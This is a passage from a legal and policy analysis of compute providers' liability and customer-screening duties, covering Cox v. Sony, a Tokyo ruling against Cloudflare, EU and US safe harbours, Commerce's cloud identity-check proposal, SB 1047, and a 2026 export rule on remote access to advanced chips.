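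The contrast between Cox and X suggests that a provider can still protect itself by taking some action against infringement. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, does not think the ruling lets platforms ignore takedown notices. But Cox won after disconnecting only 32 customers in two years, so the action may not have to be very effective.

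### The Tokyo ruling against Cloudflare

Four months before the Cox decision, a Japanese court reached nearly the opposite result. On 19 November 2025, the Tokyo District Court ordered Cloudflare to pay about 500 million yen ($3.3 million) to four manga publishers. Two pirate sites that used Cloudflare had offered more than 4,000 titles and attracted over 300 million visits a month at their peak.

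Cloudflare delivered the comics on a large scale, answering between 95% and 99% of requests from copies on its servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Tokyo District Court found Cloudflare liable for aiding copyright infringement*. The publishers sent it notices and obtained US court orders for information about its customers, but Cloudflare kept serving the sites.

The court also objected that Cloudflare had made it easier to open an account by not verifying customers' identities (Ebata, 2026, *Don’t Aid pirates*). The sites' operators therefore stayed anonymous enough to avoid enforcement even if a court ordered Cloudflare to disclose what it knew. Japan's safe harbour did not protect Cloudflare, because the sites were obviously illegal and Cloudflare could have stopped serving them.

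Japanese law can hold a helper liable without proof that it intended the wrong. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court had already upheld damages against companies that advertised on a pirate manga site and were at least negligent about the infringement. An American court applying the Cox test would ask whether Cloudflare had encouraged piracy or built a service with no substantial lawful use, and Cloudflare would probably win.

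Of these rulings, this one comes closest to a KYC duty, and the court derived it from general civil law. Ebata may be too optimistic in thinking that other content delivery companies are safe if they properly verify their customers. Shueisha's *Victory Against Cloudflare, Inc. (Copyright Infringement Judgment)* (2025), a statement by one of the winning publishers, gives equal weight to Cloudflare's failure to act on notices, so a company that knew its customers' names but ignored complaints might also lose. Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Geek Native's *Major Win for Kodansha and Shueisha as Cloudflare Hit with Piracy Fine*.

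### Safe harbours in the United States and Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, protects providers from liability for all kinds of illegal content, while Section 512 covers only copyright. Both laws require more of a company that stores material than of one that only carries it.

| Service | Main conditions of Section 512 | Main conditions of the DSA |
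|---|---|---|
| Conduit, such as internet access | Terminate repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances | Do not start the transmission, choose its recipients or change its contents |
| Cache, which keeps temporary copies | The same, and respond to takedown notices | Remove a copy on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
| Host, such as cloud storage | The same as a cache, and act quickly on learning of an infringement | Act quickly on learning of illegal activity or content |

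Under the DSA, a conduit can keep its protection even if it knows what a customer is doing, but a host cannot. A compute provider would normally count as a host for the code and model weights on its machines. If it loses the protection, a claimant still has to show that the provider broke some other national or EU law, much as Sony had to prove its case after Cox lost the American safe harbour.

The DSA forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor customers or search for illegal activity. A rule that made cloud companies inspect every customer's work for dangerous models would probably conflict with this ban. A duty to verify customers' identities or count chip-hours might not, since a provider can do both without looking at the customer's content.

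Authorities can still issue orders about particular illegal content or request information about particular customers. Other laws determine who may issue an order, but the DSA requires the order to state its legal basis, reasons and territorial scope, and requires the provider to tell the authority promptly whether and when it complied.

Section 230, a 1996 law, gives American providers a broader immunity. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service usually keeps this immunity even after it learns that a post is defamatory. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a company is often safe whether it removes material or leaves it up. The law does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so Cox could not use it against Sony.

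### A warning about a cyberweapon

Suppose a security researcher warns an American cloud company that a customer is using rented chips to train a model to break into hospital computers. The researcher identifies the account and attaches messages in which the customer discusses the plan. The company's staff read the warning and do nothing. Two months later, the customer shuts down dozens of hospitals and several patients die. The hospitals and the patients' families sue the cloud company.

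Cox and Section 512 do not apply directly, since nobody infringed a copyright. If a judge borrowed the Cox test, the company would probably win, because it never encouraged attacks and its chips have many lawful uses. It would probably lose under the trademark test. As Ochoa points out, the Supreme Court held in 1982 that a supplier is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark.

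Section 230 might defeat a claim that the company should have deleted malicious code its customer was publishing. It is a weaker defence to a claim about renting out the chips, because that claim does not treat the company as a publisher. In 2021 a federal appeals court drew a similar distinction when it allowed parents to sue Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over a feature that displayed users' speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast.

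The company's best precedent is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, and the man's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. Under US anti-terrorism law, anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack is liable to its victims. The relatives said the companies knew that the group used their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. They had treated the group like any other user, and the relatives had not shown a meaningful link between the platforms and this attack. The Court also knew of no duty requiring the companies to cut off customers after discovering illegal use, though it accepted that such a duty might exist in other situations.

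The anti-terrorism law would apply only if a designated terrorist organisation was behind the hospital attack. Even then, the cloud company could argue that it had been as passive as Twitter. But it had been warned about one account and one plan, and its chips were a direct means of carrying out that plan. The Court in Taamneh left room for liability when a company sells something very dangerous or provides a routine service in an unusual way. It cited its 1943 decision about a drug company that mailed morphine to a customer in far larger amounts than normal. If the cloud company's sales staff had given the customer a discount on thousands more chips after the warning, a court might see a resemblance to the morphine case.

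Copyright doctrine is a poor guide to negligence. In a negligence case, the families would accuse the cloud company of its own carelessness, so they would not have to prove that it intended to help the attacker. State courts decide most such cases, and the Supreme Court's reading of the Copyright Act does not bind them on negligence. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives the families a promising argument. Under it, a person is negligent if they let someone else use a thing under their control when they know, or should know, that the user is likely to endanger others with it.

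The families would still face serious obstacles. American courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for failing to prevent another's crime, and the cloud company would argue that the attacker's decision was the real cause of the deaths. Their claim seems to have a real chance, mainly because the warning was so specific, but no leading case settles it. The hospitals might do worse than the families, because many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

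To convict the company of aiding the attack, prosecutors would normally have to show that it did something to help and intended the crime to succeed. Deliberately avoiding the truth, or "willful blindness," can sometimes count as knowledge. In a patent case that Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company that told its staff to delete warnings unread might meet that test, but one whose staff read the warning and did nothing would be better described as knowing and indifferent.

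Some criminal laws are stricter. Knowingly providing services to a designated foreign terrorist organisation is a crime in the United States even if the provider does not want an attack to happen. Providers can also face penalties under export law if the customer is abroad.

The company would be at greater legal risk in the EU. EU countries must make it a crime to create hacking tools intending them to be used illegally, so the customer's work could be illegal before the attack. A warning removes the DSA's protection if it is detailed enough for a diligent provider to recognise the illegality without careful legal analysis. This warning was probably detailed enough, because the customer's messages were attached.

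The DSA also requires hosts to promptly tell the police or courts if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An attack on hospitals is clearly such a crime. The company would have broken the DSA itself by staying silent, and could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. It would only have had to report what it had learned, not search for the danger. The same duty might not cover a customer planning to empty bank accounts.

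A Japanese court could ask whether the company negligently helped the attacker. The warning would count against the company, as would renting out the chips without checking the customer's identity. But the Tokyo ruling concerned copyright, and a court might hesitate to extend it to an attack that had not yet happened when the company received the warning.

### Whether AI duties need a statute

American compute providers could reasonably conclude that they have no general duty to look for dangerous customers. In Cox, the majority observed that when Congress makes someone liable for another's wrongs, it ordinarily does so expressly, and said it was "loath to expand such liability" beyond earlier cases. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the ruling may indicate how courts will treat AI models and cloud platforms. Together with Taamneh, Cox makes a new federal duty to cut off customers unlikely unless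 Congress acts.

A statute is even more necessary for customer checks and reports of large training runs. A judge in a damages case cannot sensibly set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations or create an office to receive the reports. Lawsuits also start after somebody has been harmed, whereas these duties are meant to detect a dangerous project before it causes harm. Sometimes an existing statute would be enough, because Congress has already given the executive branch broad powers over exports and, during national emergencies, over foreign transactions.

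The claim is weaker for a duty to respond to a specific warning. State courts could develop such a duty through negligence law, much as the Tokyo court built on Japan's civil code. But that might take years, the duty might differ from state to state, and the first ruling would probably follow a disaster.

After Cox, a safe harbour for compute providers that verify their customers would be worth little to companies that already expect to win most lawsuits over their customers' conduct. Congress would have to make them liable first, or require the checks and punish companies that skip them. The Congressional Research Service suggests a similar choice for copyright, where Congress could rewrite the liability standard or make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory. Members of both chambers have also proposed letting courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, according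 to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*.

### Strict liability and over-blocking

Strict liability would make a provider pay for the harm its customers caused even if it had been careful. The danger is that providers would drop many innocent customers to avoid a few guilty ones. A provider that cared only about money would close an account when:

probability that the customer causes harm × damages > profit from keeping the customer

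Suppose Cox made $300 a year in profit from each household and had to pay $100,000, roughly the jury's figure, for each infringed song. It would gain by disconnecting any household with more than a 0.3% chance of infringing one song that year. It could disconnect 300 innocent households and still lose less than it would by keeping one that infringed. Cox would ignore what those households lose, though some might need the connection for work or medical care.

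For compute, the same rule could be too harsh on small customers and too lenient on large ones. Suppose a provider earns a 30% profit on its rentals and would owe $50 million for a cyberattack:

| | Eight chips for a year | Training run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rental income | About $144,000 | $250 million |
| Profit | About $43,000 | $75 million |
| Probability of an attack at which dropping the customer pays | About 0.09% | None: the profit exceeds the damages |

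The provider would drop the small customer over a suspicion that was almost certainly wrong. It would keep the large one even if it were sure an attack was coming, unless it also feared prosecution or damage to its reputation. The provider could investigate instead, but if that cost $50,000, closing the small account would be cheaper. A university group testing software for security flaws might look suspicious enough to lose access to its chips.

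Providers may over-block even when the law requires proof of knowledge. In March 2018, the classified-ads website Craigslist closed its entire American personals section within days of Congress passing the sex-trafficking law that also led Cloudflare to drop a few sites. Most of the section's users had nothing to do with trafficking, but Craigslist said it could not take the risk.

A negligence rule reduces this danger because a provider that investigates a warning properly can keep the customer without having to pay damages if that decision turns out to be wrong. A safe harbour can do the same more predictably by listing the required steps in advance. Under either rule, a rival could falsely accuse an AI developer a few days before a training run ends, and a nervous provider might stop the run before investigating. Section 512 lets people harmed by a knowingly false takedown notice sue the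 sender. A law for compute providers could go further and let only a regulator trigger a shutdown, with private warnings leading to an investigation instead.

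## The US proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers

Any duty for American compute providers to look for dangerous customers would probably have to come from Congress or a regulator rather than the courts. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models. The industry's trade associations opposed the proposal, and it has never taken effect.

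### What Commerce proposed

The proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to spy and steal data, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identity checks for cloud customers in Executive Order 13984, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). President Biden added AI to the plan in October 2023, when he ordered Commerce in Executive Order 14110 to cover those resellers and to require reports on large AI training runs.

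The Department of Commerce's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defines IaaS broadly enough to cover even free trials. Commerce interpreted the definition to include content delivery and domain name lookup, but not domain name registration. Cloudflare would therefore probably have had much the same duties as Amazon Web Services.

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and follow it:

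1. Ask every new customer for enough information to tell whether the customer is American.
2. Collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. If the customer is a company, identify anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it.
3. Verify these identities, with documents or in some other way, before opening the account.
4. Keep the records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account.
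5. Certify to Commerce every year that the programme is up to date.

Providers could have chosen how to check customers' identities and adapted the checks to the risk. They would have had to make foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop any reseller that failed to fix its problems within 30 days. A provider could have avoided the identity checks, but not the reports on AI training, by convincing Commerce that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse.

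The proposal would also have let Commerce make providers refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign hacker, or for a country where many people misused American servers. But the draft gave providers at least 180 days to comply, so a customer could finish a 90-day training run before a provider had to act.

A provider would have had 15 days to report a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks, but it would not have had to stop the training run. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's precautions against theft of the model weights. The duty would have applied even if the provider had only a strong reason to suspect such a run, so ignoring the facts would not have protected it. The duty would also have covered an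 American company's investment in a foreign developer if the investment was partly in cloud credits. Commerce planned to set the technical threshold later, though Biden's order had supplied a provisional one of 10^26 operations.

The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A provider that failed to report a foreign customer's $250 million training run could therefore have owed $500 million. Deliberate violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

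Commerce has not issued a final rule. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs. The basis for the identity checks survives because Trump issued the 2021 order himself. In March 2026 he extended the national emergency on which that order rests, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). A summary of the trade rules on Commerce's 2026 agenda by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, does not list the proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn. Commerce could presumably revive the identity checks without a new order, but there is little sign that it plans to.

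### What the companies told Commerce

None of the main filings opposed the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. CCIA, whose members include major cloud companies, called better cyber defence a shared goal in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized hosts, data centres, cloud companies and domain registrars, also accepted that the threat was urgent.

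The Coalition came closest to rejecting the proposal's premise when it argued that a cloud account is less dangerous than a cheap second-hand computer, because a provider can watch for abuse and step in. But Commerce singled out the cloud because a hacker can replace a rented server within minutes from another continent.

Most objections concerned the rule's design. The Coalition complained that the definition of IaaS could cover blogging platforms, VPNs and folders of family photographs. Commerce could fine a provider $250,000 or more for a violation, yet the draft did not say how much evidence a provider needed before treating a customer as American. CCIA objected that Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time, without notice or appeal, which would make companies hesitate to spend money on the abuse-detection programmes meant to qualify them for an exemption.

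Amazon and Microsoft made similar arguments. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Amazon called the rule ineffective and warned that it could drive customers to foreign providers. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

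Microsoft's opposition in its filing is consistent with its own 2023 proposal for customer checks. That proposal covered users of powerful AI systems, while Commerce wanted to check anyone abroad who rented a server. The narrower checks would also place little burden on a large provider, because its sales staff already know the customers concerned.

The Coalition said that providers cannot monitor what their customers run and so cannot know when one is training an AI model. Providers largely cannot monitor a customer's code, but their billing records would show an order for 60,000 chips. The Coalition wanted to let providers rely on a customer's own statement that its model was below the threshold. Its objection to what the reports had to contain was stronger, because a provider does not normally know how a customer protects its model weights.

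Some critics had no cloud business to protect. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, supported the aim but argued that the reports on training runs would break the Stored Communications Act. Under that law, a government agency generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a cloud company hand over a customer's name, address and payment details. Commerce would have collected these details routinely. This is a serious objection because a regulation cannot override a statute. Raising the reporting threshold would not answer it, but Congress could by writing an exception into the law. ITIF, a technology think tank, also supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but called the proposed solutions ineffective.

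Both trade associations preferred programmes that look for suspicious behaviour, which many providers already run. If Commerce insisted on identity checks, the Coalition wanted it to exempt services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. For other services, it wanted to let providers treat customers as American if they signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or said they were American, which would have made the checks almost useless against anyone prepared to lie.

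### The cost of 100,000 checks

Commerce estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single customer review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. For a provider with 100,000 foreign customers, the estimates give very different totals:

| | Cost per check | Cost of 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's estimate | $39 | $3.9 million |
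| Bank review, lowest cost | $500 | $50 million |
| Bank review, highest cost | $4,500 | $450 million |

Commerce's figure implies about 33,000 hours of work, or roughly 18 full-time employees for a year. The bank figures are 13 to 115 times as high.

The cost of a bank's review is a poor guide to the cost of checking most cloud customers. Almost all the banks in the survey had between 500 and 3,000 people working on these reviews, and most completed only 2,000 to 4,000 a month, so each employee finished at most about eight. This suggests that the banks were investigating companies with complicated ownership. No bank could afford to spend $500 on opening an ordinary current account. The survey also came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews and benefits if they look expensive.

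Commerce's estimate is probably too low. Twenty minutes may be enough to identify a person with a passport, but not a company with owners in several countries. Commerce also assumed that each provider would open no more than 1,000 relevant accounts a year, which is implausibly few for a large host. It budgeted separately for setting up the programme, but mainly for managers' and lawyers' time. One Coalition member thought that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million.

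A mixture of the two estimates is more realistic. Suppose 95,000 of the customers are individuals and simple businesses that cost $39 each to check, and 5,000 are companies that need a bank-style review. The total would be between $6 million and $26 million. A large cloud company could easily pay that. A small host might struggle, because a $39 check uses up almost eight months of revenue from a customer who pays $5 a month for a server.

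The dispute over cost hardly matters if checks are limited to very large customers. If 50 customers a year crossed the threshold, reviewing all of them at the highest price banks pay would cost $225,000, while a single training run of 10^26 operations would earn a cloud provider about $250 million in revenue.

### Privacy, lost customers and stolen identities

The Coalition and CCIA both argued that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. Commerce's draft supports this, because it exempted Americans from the full checks but required providers to make reasonable efforts to establish the identity of anyone who claimed to be American. CDT added that few documents would prove a customer is American, since even foreign visitors can get an American driving licence. This slightly overstates the problem, because the draft also treated anyone located in the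 United States as a "U.S. person". But a customer with a Chicago internet address may be in Moscow using a VPN, so providers would still have had to ask everyone for some kind of evidence.

The trade associations also argued that if providers had to collect information from Americans too, Commerce would be regulating purely domestic business without authority from Congress. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. No court has ruled on this objection to the proposal.

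Egan and Heim's scheme would avoid most of the privacy problem, because providers would check only customers above a high compute threshold. But it would strengthen the legal objection, because some of those customers are American companies dealing with American providers. Such a scheme would probably need a new statute.

Amazon's warning about losing customers is plausible for ordinary hosting. A small German business can choose from many European hosts, and it may not want to send identity documents to an American company that might have to show them to the US government. India's 2022 identity rule is some evidence against the warning. The large cloud companies kept investing in India after the rule took effect, so they apparently did not expect it to ruin their business. But many of their Indian customers needed machines in the country and could not easily leave.

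A developer that needs 60,000 chips has far fewer alternatives, and an identity check is a minor inconvenience in a $250 million contract. It might object more to the reports on training runs, because the US government would learn of its plans within weeks. A developer with ties to another government might go elsewhere for that reason alone.

The claim that checks would not stop abuse has some official support. In September 2023 the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee reported that making providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. According to the Coalition, which quotes the report, the committee thought hackers might hijack legitimate customers' machines or move to uncooperative hosts abroad, and warned that the checks could enlarge the market for stolen identities. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a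 hacking group that American officials link to China. The group works through other people's routers and security cameras, so it does not need to open a cloud account.

The committee's conclusion deserves some caution because its members are mostly executives of telecommunications and technology companies, and it acknowledged that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the alternatives. It recommended that the government first develop best practices against abuse and then consider identity checks, so it did not reject the checks outright. Commerce's aim was to leave the police with records they could follow, which is more modest than stopping every hacker.

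The committee was considering hackers, who may need only one cheap server for a few days and can abandon it when someone notices. A developer on a large training run has to keep the same account for months, pay an enormous bill and deal with a sales team, so a stolen credit card is useless, though a shell company might still work. But checks limited to customers with large training runs would do nothing about the hackers who prompted Trump's order. Commerce had tried to address both hackers and large training runs with one rule, and most of the industry's objections were to the part about hackers.

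### SB 1047 and the laws of 2026

California nearly adopted checks for large customers only. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on AI developers, but it also had rules for operators of a "computing cluster", defined as a set of connected machines that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly 50,000 H100s, depending on how one measures a chip's peak speed.

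The rules applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. At first, this meant mainly models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- log the customer's access, keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
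- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties applied to all customers of this size, so operators would not have had to work out which ones were foreign. The bill also went further than Commerce did towards making providers enforcers, but it required only that operators be able to shut a customer down and did not specify when they had to do so.

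The definition of a cluster left a gap, because a developer could have rented 30,000 chips for 180 days, instead of 60,000 for 90, from a smaller company whose machines fell below the limit. The penalties were also mild. A cluster operator could have been fined at most $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million in total for related violations, which is 4% of the income from a $250 million training run. Commerce's proposal would have allowed a penalty 50 times that $10 million cap for failing to report the same run.

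Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky ways, and he did not specifically criticise the duties for cluster operators. Wiener left those duties out of his next bill, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers, as do New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect in January 2027. None of the three laws makes a company that only rents out chips identify its customers, report their training runs or cut off their access.

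The main federal bills of 2026, including the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, also focus on developers and their models. None of the three has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act might apply to a compute provider, but only if it hosts a dangerous model. These measures are more likely to cover compute providers as developers of their own models. Google, for example, could have to meet safety rules for its Gemini models but have no duty to ask what its cloud customers are training.

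## The 2026 US rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies

The US Commerce Department's proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers stalled, but the department used its export powers to regulate many of the same rentals. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to an overseas data centre has needed a US licence if they know that the data centre will rent a large amount of computing to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. To comply, data centres have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers.

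The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a national security control that aims to keep certain countries from using American chips for AI that could support weapons programmes, cyber-espionage or disinformation. An American or European customer can train a far more dangerous model without being subject to it. But the rule is in force and applies directly to compute providers, so it is closer to the proposed AI safety duties than blocking orders or copyright lawsuits are.

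### Why renting was not an export

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia sends in data and gets back results, but the chips stay in Malaysia. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, the Bureau allowed a company to let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they could not download it or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

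This gap grew much larger in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China but not rentals. Many Chinese AI companies now train their models on computing capacity rented abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which now covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department could then require a licence for renting out access to chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval.

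Commerce's rule works without the bill because it regulates the export of chips to a data centre according to who will use them there. It therefore covers only data centres outside the United States. The rule does not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips are not exported, but the bill could cover that rental.

Commerce also acted quickly. It filed the rule on 16 November as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before public comment, and it came into force three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment. By contrast, Commerce still hasn't finalized its 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers.

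### Who needs a licence

The rule applies to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give one of these companies more than a set amount of computing, directly or through someone else. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

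In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. The government can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a data centre operator that never asks who owns a large customer is taking a risk. This standard is much stricter than the intent test in *Cox v. Sony*.

The rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Suppose a Malaysian operator's customer is a Singapore company owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, which is owned by a company in Hangzhou. The operator has to trace the ownership to Hangzhou and treat the customer as Chinese. A Chinese investor with a 10% stake would not normally make the customer Chinese, but the operator would have to check whether the investor controlled it in some other way. A company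 that had really moved its headquarters from China to Singapore might fall outside the rule.

The duty to get a licence continues after the chips arrive. If an operator buys them for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese one, the operator may need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

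Operators that were already renting this much computing to such companies when the Bureau published the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, because the Bureau does not think they pose the same threat. Providers will find this exemption the hardest part of the rule to apply. A large social media company may train both a recommender system and a general AI model, and a provider that cannot see the company's code may have to take its word for which one it is training. Software that recognises AI training from power readings might not help, because recommender systems need training too.

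A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau considers chips sent to these countries more likely than usual to be diverted to unauthorised destinations. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can, so it may object less to the rule. The exemption does not let it rent unlimited computing to Chinese companies from that data centre.

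### What 12 million units means in chips

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast chips can calculate. For a single chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Chips can process shorter numbers faster, but with less precision. The calculation uses whichever length gives the highest TPP, and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. A total TPP of 12 million is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

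| Nvidia chip | Peak speed used in the calculation | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second | About 36,000 | About 330 |
| B300 | Up to 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second | About 60,000 | About 200 |

The B300 reaches the limit with so few chips because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. It is not much faster than the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so a customer who needs 16-bit arithmetic for training can rent less of it on B300s than on B200s before the rule applies.

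Renting 760 H100s at two dollars an hour each would cost about $13 million a year. That is a large contract for a small neocloud, but a training run of 10^26 operations would take those chips almost 20 years.

The limit still allows serious AI work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A cluster just under the limit could supply that in five months. This is possible because TPP measures how much computing power a customer has at one time. A limit on total operations, such as the 10^26 in President Biden's order, would cover a customer that used a small cluster for long enough.

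A customer might also try to stay under the limit by renting 500 H100s at each of three sites. The rule therefore counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data between them so that they operate as one. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines they rent to Chinese customers separate from the rest. But if the three sites belong to unrelated companies, each might be unaware of the other two rentals. Splitting a training run across sites would slow it down, but running copies of a finished model at separate sites is easy because each copy needs only a few chips.

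### Nvidia's conditions on cloud companies

The clearest response has come from Nvidia, which sells the chips and began restricting customers before the government required it. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company had more than halved the number of Asian customers it allowed to buy AI chips and had tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

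In early November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data centre companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the condition applied only to new contracts, and sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. It has also reportedly asked neoclouds for lists of their customers, which would let it check their claims.

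Nvidia's 51% condition can allow rentals that the government's rule restricts, and forbid rentals that the rule allows. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition, but if one company rented them all, it would have more than six times the government's limit. A data centre with only 1,000 H100s could rent 600 to a Chinese company without a licence, but would break Nvidia's condition. The condition limits a cloud company's dependence on Chinese customers more than it limits those customers' access to computing.

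A spoken condition also lacks the features that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, considered necessary for due process. It gives a cloud company no public text to consult and probably no one to appeal to. Some companies expect to lose money. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes the quote "It will definitely hurt business" and describes foreign cloud providers as scrambling to respond.

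*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that after Commerce issued the rule, Nvidia warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which relays another Financial Times report. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia was only obeying the rule if the halt was limited to shipments that now need a licence. Halting shipments to American companies' data centres in those countries as well would go further than the rule requires, much as Craigslist closed its whole American personals section when a new law made part of it risky.

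Nvidia had unusual reasons to be cautious. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before Commerce issued the rule, after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. American officials think Megaspeed may have funnelled Nvidia's chips to China, according to Stan. A chip company under less suspicion might not restrict its customers so readily.

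Most of the other reactions so far are statements, which don't show whether a company will obey the rule. Nvidia still argues publicly that the United States cannot win the AI race "unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Companies and trade associations have until 19 January 2027 to send comments to the Bureau. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the limit and how linked data centres are added up to be important issues.

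Better evidence will come from whether data centres apply for licences, reduce their Chinese customers' use below the limit or end the contracts. There is little public evidence yet that any has done so because of the rule, which is unsurprising because existing services have until February to comply.

### The threat to cut off future chips

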